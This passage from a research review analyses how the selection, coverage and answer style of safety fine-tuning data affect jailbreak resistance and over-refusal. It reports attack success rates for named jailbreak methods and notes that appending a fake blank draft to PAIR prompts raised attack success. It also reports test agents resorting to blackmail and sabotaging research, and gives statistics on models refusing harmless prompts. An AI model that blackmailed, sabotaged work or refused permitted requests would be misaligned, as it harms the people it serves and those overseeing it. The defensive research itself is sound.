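The 12 wins are also weaker evidence than 12 independent wins would be. Both tests used the same models, and the selection rule adds prompts one at a time, so a larger selected set can contain all of a smaller one. Kang and colleagues report one figure per set, without error bars, so it's unclear how much results vary from one random set to another.

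They conclude that covering a model's own representations works better than covering categories that people have named, but they compared it with random choice, not with such categories. A direct test would have compared it with taking about three prompts from each of the 32 attacks. In separate experiments on mathematics, they clustered training examples by ordinary text embeddings, and no cluster beat random choice by even 1%. That gives some reason to prefer activations, though the result may not hold for jailbreaks.

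### Covering safety features, word by word

While principal component analysis reduces activations to a few directions, a sparse autoencoder represents them with a very large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from those features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. One public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features, of which about 50 are active on any one token. One feature is active on references to biological weapons, and another on question marks.

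Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used this autoencoder to build a dataset called LIS, short for "Less is Safer". (They are not the team behind *Less is Enough*.) Half of its 2,400 examples come from TRIDENT-EDGE, the disguised part of TRIDENT. The researchers chose them like this:

1. Run every TRIDENT-EDGE prompt through the model and note which features become active anywhere in it.
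2. Do the same for Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and give each feature a safety score that compares how often it is active in the two datasets. Keep the features with a positive score.
3. Pick the prompt that activates the most safety features per word.
4. Keep picking prompts in this way, counting only features that no chosen prompt has activated yet, until there are 1,200.

If a feature is active in a share *pₛ* of the safety prompts and a share *p₉* of the general ones, then, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero:

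safety score = ln [*pₛ* / (1 − *pₛ*)] − ln [*p₉* / (1 − *p₉*)]

This lets rare features score highly. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts scores about 3.0. One active in 50% and 45% scores only 0.2, even though its two percentages are further apart.

Dividing by the number of words matters because long prompts activate more features, so the method would otherwise mostly choose long jailbreaks. One of the first prompts it chose was a 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud through legal loopholes, which touches on several risks. The method ranked a 212-word prompt last of 18,773 because most of the text was background and the harmful part repeated a single theme three times.

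The list of safety features is very loose, with 54,390 entries, or about 41% of the whole dictionary. The researchers labeled 40 of the 50 highest-scoring features as concerning safety, but the other ten include features for pedicures and anime communities. A language model judging the features from their descriptions counted only about 14% of the 54,390 as related to safety, so the method also covers a good deal of variety unrelated to safety. Even so, the 1,200 selected prompts activate 91.7% of the safety features on the language model's list, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size.

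Li and colleagues settled on 1,200 after training on different numbers of TRIDENT-EDGE examples and testing on 2,000 held-out prompts from the same dataset.

| Safety examples | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% |
| 800 | 1.85% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% |

The curve is nearly flat after 1,000 examples. The number of unsafe answers out of 2,000 fell from 20 at 1,000 examples to 14 at 1,800, a difference that could be chance. But the test prompts use the same six disguises as the training set, and the curve for unseen attacks might flatten much later.

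### Was it the coverage that helped?

To test their selection rule, Li and colleagues chose 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-CORE, the undisguised part of TRIDENT, in five ways:

- at random;
- to cover as few safety features as possible;
- by k-means, which sorts text embeddings into clusters and takes representative prompts from each;
- to cover as many safety features as possible, ignoring length;
- to cover as many as possible per word.

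They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on six tests.

| Selection | HarmEval | S-Eval, plain | SALAD-Bench, plain | S-Eval, jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks | Jailbreak-Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.73 | 8.02 | 3.49 | 24.34 | 19.68 | 21.29 |
| Least coverage | 2.00 | 6.82 | 2.27 | 26.36 | 21.76 | 20.00 |
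| K-means | 1.64 | 7.46 | 2.70 | 24.41 | 17.76 | 19.35 |
| Most coverage | 5.82 | 9.25 | 4.41 | 16.91 | 11.78 | 17.42 |
| Most coverage per word | 0.55 | 6.35 | 2.23 | 17.31 | 10.02 | 16.77 |

Choosing examples by coverage per word gives the lowest rate on five of the six tests, and its rate on SALAD-Bench jailbreaks is about half the random set's. None of the training requests were disguised, so the model became more resistant to jailbreaks solely because of which plain requests were chosen.

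Li and colleagues cite the set with the least coverage as further support, describing it as performing badly. But it did better than the random set on three of the six tests and worse on the other three, and the two sets' average unsafe rates are almost identical, at 13.2% and 13.1%. One of the three better results is a difference of only about two prompts on a small test, but the two on plain requests are harder to dismiss. If coverage were the main cause of safety, deliberately minimizing it should have made the model clearly less safe.

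Prompt length could explain part of this pattern. Minimizing coverage probably picks short prompts, which resemble plain test requests, while maximizing it without regard to length picks long ones, which resemble jailbreaks. Each set did relatively well on the kind of test prompt it resembled. But length doesn't explain why choosing by coverage per word did well on both kinds.

The winning rule may instead work because it finds clearer examples. It favors prompts in which nearly every word contributes to the harm, and these might teach refusal better even if they all concerned the same few harms. Ranking prompts by safety features per word, without requiring the features to be new, would separate this effect from coverage, but Li and colleagues didn't include a set chosen this way.

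The training settings also matter. The researchers used a very low learning rate for this comparison, partly because it made the differences between datasets easy to see. In their main experiments, which used a learning rate ten times as high, training on 2,400 random TRIDENT-CORE examples gave an unsafe rate of 10% on S-Eval's jailbreaks, compared with 17% for the best selected sets in the table. Some of the improvement may come from using twice as many examples.

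They also trained the same model at the higher rate, once on 2,400 TRIDENT-EDGE examples chosen for coverage and once on 2,400 random ones. The average unsafe rate over the six tests was 2.1% with the selected examples and 2.3% with the random ones. The selected examples produced slightly more over-refusal (56% against 52%). Selection therefore made almost no difference to safety with ordinary training and a couple of thousand examples.

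### A small sample against the full dataset

The same experiments compare random samples with the full datasets they came from. All figures are percentages for the Llama model. Over-refusal is the average refusal rate across five tests of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Training set | Examples | Unsafe, S-Eval jailbreaks | Unsafe, all six tests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-EDGE, random | 2,400 | 8.14 | 2.26 | 52.05 |
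| TRIDENT-EDGE, full | 19,000 | 7.25 | 1.97 | 49.16 |
| TRIDENT-CORE, random | 2,400 | 9.96 | 3.07 | 47.82 |
| TRIDENT-CORE, full | 26,000 | 8.33 | 2.52 | 50.70 |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 32.11 | 17.74 | 36.83 |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 23.34 | 10.75 | 28.52 |
| LIS | 2,400 | 12.54 | 4.38 | 27.73 |

Training on eight times as many TRIDENT-EDGE examples reduced failures on S-Eval's jailbreaks by about a tenth. Training on a hundred times as many WildJailbreak examples reduced them by about a quarter. Replacing a random sample of WildJailbreak with a random sample of TRIDENT-EDGE of the same size reduced them by three quarters.

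That switch does not isolate the effect of content. About half of WildJailbreak consists of harmless prompts with helpful answers, so a sample of 2,400 has only about 1,200 harmful prompts. But training on the full dataset, which has roughly 130,000 harmful prompts, still left the model less safe than training on 2,400 examples from TRIDENT. Coverage of attack styles is unlikely to explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues found that the tactics in WildJailbreak and TRIDENT-EDGE are about equally varied.

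Over-refusal probably explains some of it. The models trained on TRIDENT refused about half of the harmless prompts, and the harmless half of WildJailbreak trains models against such refusals. Li and colleagues also left out the general instructions that WildJailbreak's creators mixed into their training, which could have changed both rates.

LIS has the best balance between safety and answering harmless prompts. The researchers combine the average rates of the two into an F1 score, on which LIS gets 82, full WildJailbreak 79, and the TRIDENT sets between 64 and 68. On safety alone, LIS does worse than a random TRIDENT sample of the same size. The trade-off is sharper with Qwen3.5 9B, where LIS leaves 26% of answers to S-Eval's jailbreaks unsafe, against 13% for random TRIDENT-EDGE examples, but cuts over-refusal from 35% to 16%.

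The balance comes mainly from the other half of LIS, 1,200 harmless prompts that look harmful. One model rewrote mild prompts until a guard model flagged them, while another checked that they were still harmless. The researchers didn't test these harmless prompts with 1,200 random TRIDENT-EDGE prompts, which would have shown how much coverage adds to the balance. When they rebuilt LIS with the language model's much shorter list of safety features, the average unsafe rate stayed at 4.4%, but over-refusal on the Llama model rose from 28% to 39%.

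### Choosing examples the model gets wrong

Examples can also be chosen by criteria other than coverage. STAR-1, for example, kept the 1,000 examples that GPT-4o scored highest. Other researchers choose the examples that a particular model handles worst.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on the hardest half of a set of safety prompts with training on a random half. Where some attacks still worked after training, the hard half gave the lower attack success rate. However, on two sets of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 49% and 51% after training on the hard half, compared with 30% and 40% after training on the random half. The paper suggests that a random half, which includes easier prompts, teaches a model to make finer distinctions.

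*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It selects the examples on which a model's internal refusal signal drops most sharply just before the answer. Training on 700 examples selected this way from 40,000 in WildJailbreak gave about the same safety as training on all 40,000. Filtering with a guard model took 5,616 examples to get similar results, and filtering by keywords took 21,566. The baselines didn't include 700 random examples, which might have come close because the first examples added usually improve safety the most.

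### Choosing for a model that will change later

Fine-tuning a finished model for a new task can undo some of its safety training, as Guan and colleagues found with harmless instructions. Mixing safety examples into the new data helps, and careful selection seems to help most when there are few of them. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) tests a selection rule that favors refusals and spreads them over harm categories. Without any safety examples, the attack success rate was about 58%. With 150, it was 20.4% for the selected set and 27.4% for a random one. With 500, it was 7.8% and 8.7%.

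Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, studied a harder case, in which 10% of the new data are harmful requests with harmful answers. They added safety examples equal to 3% of the new data. Their selection rule gives each candidate a relevance *q*, its highest cosine similarity to anything in the new data, and scores a set *C* as follows:

score = (product of *qᵢ*⁸ over *C*) × det(*K*)

The table *K* holds the similarities between the chosen examples, and its determinant is smaller when the examples are more similar. For two examples with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.99. The first factor increases with relevance, and replacing an example of relevance 0.95 with one of 0.90 cuts the score by about a third. An exact search for the best set would take too long, so the method adds one example at a time.

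The second part of SPARD is a projection step. After each update on the new data, the method measures the model's loss on a safety example and, if the loss is too high, adjusts the weights to lower it. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent for Qwen 2.5 7B over four harmful datasets mixed into math problems. The random figure without projection comes from a test of Bianchi and colleagues' method, which only mixes in random safety examples.

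| Safety examples | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|
| Least relevant | 58.8 | 82.1 |
| Random | 15.9 | 73.6 |
| Most relevant | 16.5 | 74.6 |
| Relevant and varied | 9.5 | 74.9 |

Without any safety examples, the rate was 87.9%. With projection, choosing examples for relevance alone did no better than choosing at random, but choosing for both relevance and variety cut the rate by 6 points. Without projection, the training method made weaker use of the examples, and neither selection rule beat random choice.

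Because the new data include the harmful examples, the most "relevant" safety examples are likely to be those that resemble the attack, and the test prompts come from the same datasets. SPARD therefore shows that variety helps defend against a known attack. The test prompts are also mostly undisguised, so the results concern how well refusal survives fine-tuning more than resistance to jailbreaks.

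Developers sometimes fine-tune a model that another developer has already safety-trained. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026, first released in 2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues safety-trained Llama 2 7B on different subsets of 7,774 examples, which they chose by similarity to the data for a later task. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 300 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning on two harmless tasks, general instructions (Alpaca) and chat summaries (SAMSum).

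| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 random | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 5,000 random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

The choice of safety subset made no difference before the later task. Afterward, the examples least similar to that task's data held up best, the opposite of SPARD's result. The order of training may explain this. SPARD trains on safety and harmful examples together, so the safety examples need to resemble the harmful ones to counteract them. In the other experiment, training on the safety examples ends before the later task begins. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that training on similar data then changes the same internal connections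 and overwrites the refusals.

The differences between subsets are small and not entirely consistent. The random subset of 1,000 examples did worse than the most similar 1,000 after later training on Alpaca. After later training on deliberately harmful data, the least similar subset did worst of the three with 5,000 examples. Quantity had a more consistent effect. Using all 7,774 examples left the model safer than using any of the 5,000-example subsets, both before the later training and after each of the four tasks tested.

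## Do the answers matter more than the prompts?

Most of the experiments on quantity and variety changed only the prompts, so they can't show whether the content of the answers matters more. Few experiments isolate the effect of the answers, because a team that writes better answers usually changes the prompts as well.

### Three kinds of answer

Suppose the prompt asks for ways to make counterfeit money. The target answer could be:

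- a fixed refusal: "Sorry, I can't help with that."
- a refusal with reasons: "Sorry, I can't help with that. Counterfeiting is a crime and can lead to prison."
- a worked safety analysis: "The user wants to produce fake banknotes. That is a financial crime, which the rules forbid me to assist. Sorry, I can't help with that."

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) penalizes the model for every token of the target answer that it finds unlikely. If *x* is the prompt and *yₜ* is token number *t* of the answer:

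loss = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

Once the model has memorized a fixed refusal, it can predict every token after the first with near certainty, so the example teaches it little except when to start refusing. It may be able to decide that from an alarming word in the prompt. A refusal that gives reasons also trains the model to predict text that depends on the request, but the reasons come after the refusal has begun. If the response analyzes the request first, the model restates it in plain words before deciding whether to refuse, which should help against jailbreaks that disguise the request.

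*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) uses a typical template. The model summarizes what the user wants, explains which of eight harm categories the request falls under, and then refuses.

### The same prompts with different answers

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied only the answers. They took 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' data, added 1,024 general instructions, and had a language model edit the safe answers into three versions. They then fine-tuned four base models on each version. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over four jailbreak-style benchmarks.

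| Model | Refusal only | Refusal with reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Adding reasons to the refusals helped Mistral a lot, helped Llama and Gemma a little, and made no real difference to Qwen. Dropping the refusals and keeping only the reasons changed little.

The answers had a much larger effect on over-refusal, and this effect depended on the number of safety examples. The next table shows the percentage of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the Llama model fully or partly refused.

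| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal with reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54 | 60 | 35 |
| 512 | 68 | 63 | 29 |
| 1,024 | 75 | 64 | 33 |

Quadrupling the data made the model much more likely to refuse harmless prompts when the answers were fixed refusals, but not when they gave only reasons. Some of the over-refusal that other studies attribute to too many safety examples may therefore come from the repetitive answers in those examples.

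The repeated opening seems to be part of the problem, even when it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim began every reasons-only answer with "Thank you for asking!", over-refusal in the Llama model rose from 35% to 55%. Replacing the standard refusal with 15 different wordings, while keeping the reasons the same, cut Llama's over-refusal from 60% to 45% without making it less safe on plain harmful requests. For Mistral, more varied refusals reduced over-refusal from 48% to 37% but raised compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests from 1% to 10%.

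### A thousand worked analyses

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,000 safety training examples for reasoning models. They started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight harm categories, and the researchers wrote a safety policy for each. They then gave each request and the relevant policy to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o graded the results on safety, use of the relevant rules, and logic, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three.

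The last step selected for diversity. If an example's source supplies a share *s* of the remaining examples and its harm category makes up a share *c*, then:

discard score = *s* × *c*

The score is 0 if either share is below average. The procedure repeatedly removes the example with the highest score until 1,000 are left. An example from a source with a 20% share and a category with a 30% share would score 0.06, so the procedure would remove it before one with shares of 10% and 20%, which would score 0.02.

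The researchers compared this set with 1,000 lower-scoring examples from their own pipeline and with SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose answers contain reasoning but don't cite written policies. The table gives unsafe rates in percent for two Qwen reasoning models. One of the four tests uses jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and the table also lists that test's results separately.

| Training set | 1.5B, all four tests | 1.5B, WildJailbreak | 7B, all four tests | 7B, WildJailbreak |
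|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 46.8 | 54.6 | 50.0 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 | 33.9 | 25.2 | 32.9 | 36.4 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| STAR-1, lower scores, 1,000 | 24.0 | 29.6 | 16.1 | 26.0 |
| STAR-1, top scores, 1,000 | 9.7 | 15.2 | 6.7 | 12.4 |

Using 40 times as many SafeChain examples lowered the average unsafe rate by only 3 to 5 points. Choosing top-scoring examples over lower-scoring ones from the same pipeline lowered it by 9 to 14 points, which is good evidence that the grading step helps.

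The evidence for policy-based reasoning is weaker. The lower-scoring STAR-1 set beat the SafeChain sample of equal size by 10 to 17 points on average, but the two sets also contain different requests. On WildJailbreak, the small model did slightly worse with the policy-based answers. No experiment tests the diversity step. A test would need to compare the final set with 1,000 random examples from the 2,368 that got full marks.

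Wang, Tu and colleagues ran a cleaner ablation that kept all 1,000 prompts and final answers but deleted the reasoning. They ran it on reasoning models and on ordinary chat models that already had safety training. The table gives unsafe rates in percent on WildJailbreak.

| Model | Before training | With reasoning | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 46.8 | 15.2 | 36.8 |
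| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 50.0 | 12.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 46.8 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, chat | 39.6 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 7B, chat | 42.8 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 8B, chat | 26.8 | 12.8 | 0.4 |

The reasoning models needed the worked analyses, while the chat models did better without them. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar style of answer disrupts the safety behavior chat models already have.

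Some of the chat models' low rates could reflect over-refusal, since STAR-1 contains only harmful requests. Over-refusal was a problem even with the reasoning included. In two reasoning models, adding 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones cut over-refusal from 31% to 22% but raised the average unsafe rate from 6.0% to 9.7%.

### New answers to old prompts

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* trains models on ReSA, a dataset whose answers have three parts, in this order: a summary of the answer the model would naturally give, a check of that summary against safety policies, and a final answer or refusal. Users see only the last part. The idea is that even if an attacker disguises a harmful request, a useful answer to it has to contain something recognizably harmful.

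The most relevant experiment compares three training sets on the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. The first is the full WildJailbreak dataset (262,000 harmful and harmless examples) with its ordinary answers. The second has 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts with the new answers. The third, the largest ReSA set, adds about 17,000 prompts made with three attack methods, PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent according to the HarmBench classifier, which is a better measure here than Llama Guard because the team also used Llama Guard to filter its training data.

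| Attack | No extra training | 262,000, ordinary answers | 63,000, new answers | 80,000, new answers and more attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 2.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| PAIR prompts written for GPT-4o-mini | 39.6 | 31.0 | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| PAP | 27.8 | 19.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | 62.9 | 0.6 | 24.9 | 4.2 |
| ReNeLLM | 73.8 | 24.3 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| TAP | 73.5 | 52.1 | 21.1 | 9.9 |
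| Average, including two other attacks | 47.1 | 21.5 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

The new answers cut the average ASR from 21.5% to 12.1% with a quarter as many examples, so quantity can't explain the improvement. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the answers, because the team kept a harmful prompt only if a model without the usual refusals gave it an unsafe answer, which probably removed vague or ineffective prompts. The new answers also did much worse than the old ones against GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates templates written by people, although the paper reports that they did better against every attack.

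Adding attack styles helped about as much as changing the answers, bringing the average ASR down to 4.5%, so coverage evidently still mattered even with good answers. The additions included only 355 harmful GPTFuzzer prompts, yet the ASR for that attack fell from 24.9% to 4.2%. It also fell by more than half for TAP and ReNeLLM, which were absent from training. TAP is closely related to PAIR, though, so the TAP result shows transfer to a similar attack.

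Another comparison does isolate the answers. The team took the same 80,000 prompts and wrote answers in the style of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the model analyzes the request without drafting a reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average ASR over two attacks, as judged by Llama Guard, was 10.0% without the draft and 6.7% with it. Over-refusal was almost the same. The draft seems to help a little, but both formats are worked analyses, and the team didn't train on the same prompts with plain refusals. That omission matters because plain refusals did better in the STAR-1 experiment on the same two kinds of chat model.

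The headline result about small datasets has a similar limitation. The team trained Qwen on random ReSA subsets of 100 to 5,000 examples and found that 500 gave robustness comparable to the full set, and better than larger datasets with ordinary answers. But the model trained on the small subsets for 15 passes instead of 2. The subsets also came from a varied pool, so 500 random examples would include about 140 disguised harmful requests, roughly 50 of them from the three added attacks. This experiment tested plain requests and three attacks, but not TAP or ReNeLLM. Good answers may explain the result, but so may broad coverage, extra passes and the model's earlier safety training.

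The format also gives attackers something new to exploit. Adding a fake, blank draft to the end of the PAIR prompts raised the attack success rate against the Llama model from 10% to 22%.

Training without any written answers worked better still. The team used reinforcement learning on the ReSA prompts, rewarding Qwen for safe drafts, safe final answers and not refusing harmless requests. Its average ASR fell to 0.7%, compared with 4.5% after SFT. This supports the view that prompts alone don't determine robustness, but also shows that a good reward can replace carefully written answers.

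### Answers from several models

Varied prompts may improve robustness, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that varied answers reduced it in DPO training. They kept the same 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset and changed only which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the ASR in percent on 100 AdvBench requests.

| Source of the answer pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
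|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o preferred, own answer rejected | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model preferred, own answer rejected | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best and worst from 6 models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Best and worst of its own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Every model was safest when trained on pairs of its own answers, ranked by a reward model. The average attack success rate was 14% when the preferred answers were the model's own and 54% when they were GPT-4o's. The source of the answers made little difference to scores on general benchmarks.

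The proposed explanation is that the model learns to recognize who wrote an answer instead of what makes it safe. DPO minimizes:

loss = −log σ(*β* [log (π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊)) − log (π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋))])

Here π(*y*₊) and π(*y*₋) are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, π₀ denotes the same probabilities before DPO, *β* is a constant, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, the model can lower the loss just by moving toward GPT-4o's style.

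The training data fit this account. With GPT-4o's answers, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected answers nearly perfectly. With a model's own answers, preferred and rejected answers overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Models were safest when the two were moderately easy to tell apart, perhaps because a model learns little from pairs that are too similar.

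But Wang, Chen and colleagues couldn't identify the shortcut. In a related setup that paired human-chosen answers with the model's own, the attack success rate was 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the answers' lengths, 60% after cleaning up their formatting, and 53% after matching their relevance.

The pool of 11 models gave a lower average ASR than the pool of 6 (22% against 28%), and both did far better than pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own, which uses only two sources. The results therefore don't show that more diverse answers are worse. The higher ASR seems to come from taking all the preferred answers from one source and all the rejected ones from another.

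Another possible cause is that many of the pairs with GPT-4o contrasted two safe answers, because the model's own answer counted as rejected even when it was safe. In Egida's pairs, another model also wrote the preferred answers, but every rejected answer was unsafe, and the training made the models safer. This suggests that a clear contrast in safety can outweigh a difference in authorship.

### Answers that teach a principle

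The answers also mattered a great deal in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which measured misbehavior by AI agents rather than resistance to jailbreaks. In the tests, the model acted as an agent that could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. It misbehaved in 22% of cases before the extra training.

Training on about 10,000 scenarios like those in the test, in which the AI behaved well, cut the misbehavior rate only to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Restricting the datasets to 8,000 examples each gave similar results, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. However, training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

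A dataset with about a tenth as much text as the first set of scenarios generalized better. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI never has to decide whether to misbehave. Training on this dataset produced the same improvement on the original test and the best overall result on the audits.

To make this dataset, Claude revised both the users' questions and its own answers. Without the question revisions, the misbehavior rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the rate for the full process, but without the answer revisions it was 19%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than the polish of the prompts, though the kind of situation in the prompts still seems to have affected how well the training generalized.

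Prompt variety also helped in the team's reinforcement learning. Most of Claude's earlier safety training used plain conversations. The researchers kept the users' requests unchanged but varied the background instructions and added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need. This substantially reduced misbehavior in the agent tests, even though the training never required the model to use a tool.

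## Are the gains from more data really gains from wider coverage?

Coverage usually rises with the number of safety examples, and a simple probability model shows how much of a dose-response curve this alone could explain.

### How coverage grows

Suppose a pool contains *K* kinds of request, and a random example is of kind *i* with probability *pᵢ*. One example misses that kind with probability 1 − *pᵢ*, so *n* independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of at least one hit over all the kinds gives the expected coverage:

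C(*n*) = (1/*K*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

Suppose two pools of examples each contain the same 100 kinds. In the even pool, each kind makes up 1% of the examples. In the uneven pool, ten common kinds make up 90%, and the other ninety share the remaining 10% equally.

To turn coverage into an attack success rate (ASR), suppose that attacks succeed 2% of the time if the training set includes their kind and 70% of the time if it doesn't. If the test has equally many prompts of every kind, then:

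ASR = 2% × C(*n*) + 70% × (1 − C(*n*))

| Examples | Coverage, even pool | ASR, even pool | Coverage, uneven pool | ASR, uneven pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 43% | 14.8% | 60% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 27% | 19.5% | 57% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 2% | 48.4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 2% | 70.4% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 2% | 99.7% | 2% |

This imaginary model learns nothing from a second example of the same kind, yet its ASR falls smoothly and then levels off, as in the published curves. Training it on 100 examples, one of each kind, would lower ASR as much as training it on 5,000 random ones. A researcher who saw only the last column might miss this and conclude that robustness takes thousands of examples.

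The shape of the curve also depends on the test. If the test prompts come from the same uneven pool as the training examples, 90% of them belong to the ten common kinds. The first 50 examples then lower the ASR to 9%, which is about 90% of the total improvement, compared with only 15% on the balanced test. This could be why most of the benefit of training on WildJailbreak came so early for its own held-out attacks, and later for "Do Anything Now" prompts from elsewhere.

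Wider coverage can even make the attack success rate (ASR) fall steadily as data is added, without an early plateau. In many natural collections, the second most common item is about half as common as the first, the third about a third as common, and so on. If 10,000 kinds of prompts follow this pattern, and the test prompts come from the same distribution, each doubling of the training data covers roughly another 7% of the test prompts. An ASR that starts at 35% would then fall by about 2.5 percentage points per doubling until the training set reached roughly 100,000 examples. Guan and colleagues measured a decline of about 3.6 points per doubling with direct preference optimization (DPO), from a similar starting point. Their curve therefore doesn't rule out coverage as the cause, although the similarity isn't enough to confirm it.

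The formula assumes that one example of a kind is enough. If the model needs *m* examples, the term for each kind becomes the binomial probability of drawing at least *m*:

1 − Σ (*n* choose *j*) *pᵢ*ʲ (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0 to *m* − 1

If covering a kind takes five examples, 100 random examples from the even pool cover 0.3% of the kinds, 500 cover 56% and 1,000 cover 97%. Coverage now rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. In the uneven pool, 5,000 examples cover only about 69%. A flat start to the curve therefore doesn't prove that small datasets are useless, or that volume matters for its own sake. Too few training updates, as in Guan and colleagues' smallest DPO runs, would also produce a flat start.

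### What counts as a kind?

The model's weak point is *K*, the number of kinds of request, which nobody knows. A defender of the coverage view can always divide requests into finer kinds. If each new example counts as a new kind, coverage equals quantity, and no experiment could tell them apart. A fair test has to fix the list of kinds before anyone sees the results.

A human-written list may also not match the distinctions a model makes. Kang and colleagues found this mismatch in mathematics as well as in jailbreaks. They extracted the main directions of variation from two models' internal activity on the same worked solutions. In Llama 3 8B, the leading direction separated symbolic calculus from conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs, while in Qwen2.5 3B it separated symbolic calculus from proofs about strategies in games. If safety data behave the same way, the same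 training set could have different coverage for different models.

Li and colleagues' experiments allow a rough test of one definition, which treats each safety-related feature inside the model as a kind. (The coverage formula still works when one prompt activates several features, with *pᵢ* as the chance that a prompt activates feature *i*.) A set of 1,200 examples chosen for coverage left far fewer of these features inactive than a random set of the same size. Yet models trained on 2,400 examples selected each way had almost the same average unsafe rates, whereas the chosen set should have produced a much safer model if every inactive feature were a gap in its defenses. The random set would have covered more features at that size, which may have narrowed the difference. Even so, the result suggests that a model doesn't need a separate example for each feature.

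The comparison with full datasets supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, and two passes in batches of 32 would mean about 150 updates for 2,400 examples and more than 16,000 for the full WildJailbreak dataset. The full dataset therefore had more examples, at least as much coverage and about a hundred times as much training, yet it cut failures on one set of jailbreaks by only about a quarter. Li and colleagues conclude that coverage matters in safety data and scale doesn't, but their results support the doubts about scale better than the claim for coverage.

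### What coverage can't explain

On the coverage model, only the first example of a kind helps, or the first few. Several findings don't fit this.

Some gains appear when the number of examples grows but the kinds of example stay the same. Peng and colleagues' jailbreak filter improved greatly when they generated more variants of the same six attack styles. The variants did add new harms and wordings, but these count as wider coverage only if "kind" is defined more finely than by attack style, which the experiment held fixed.

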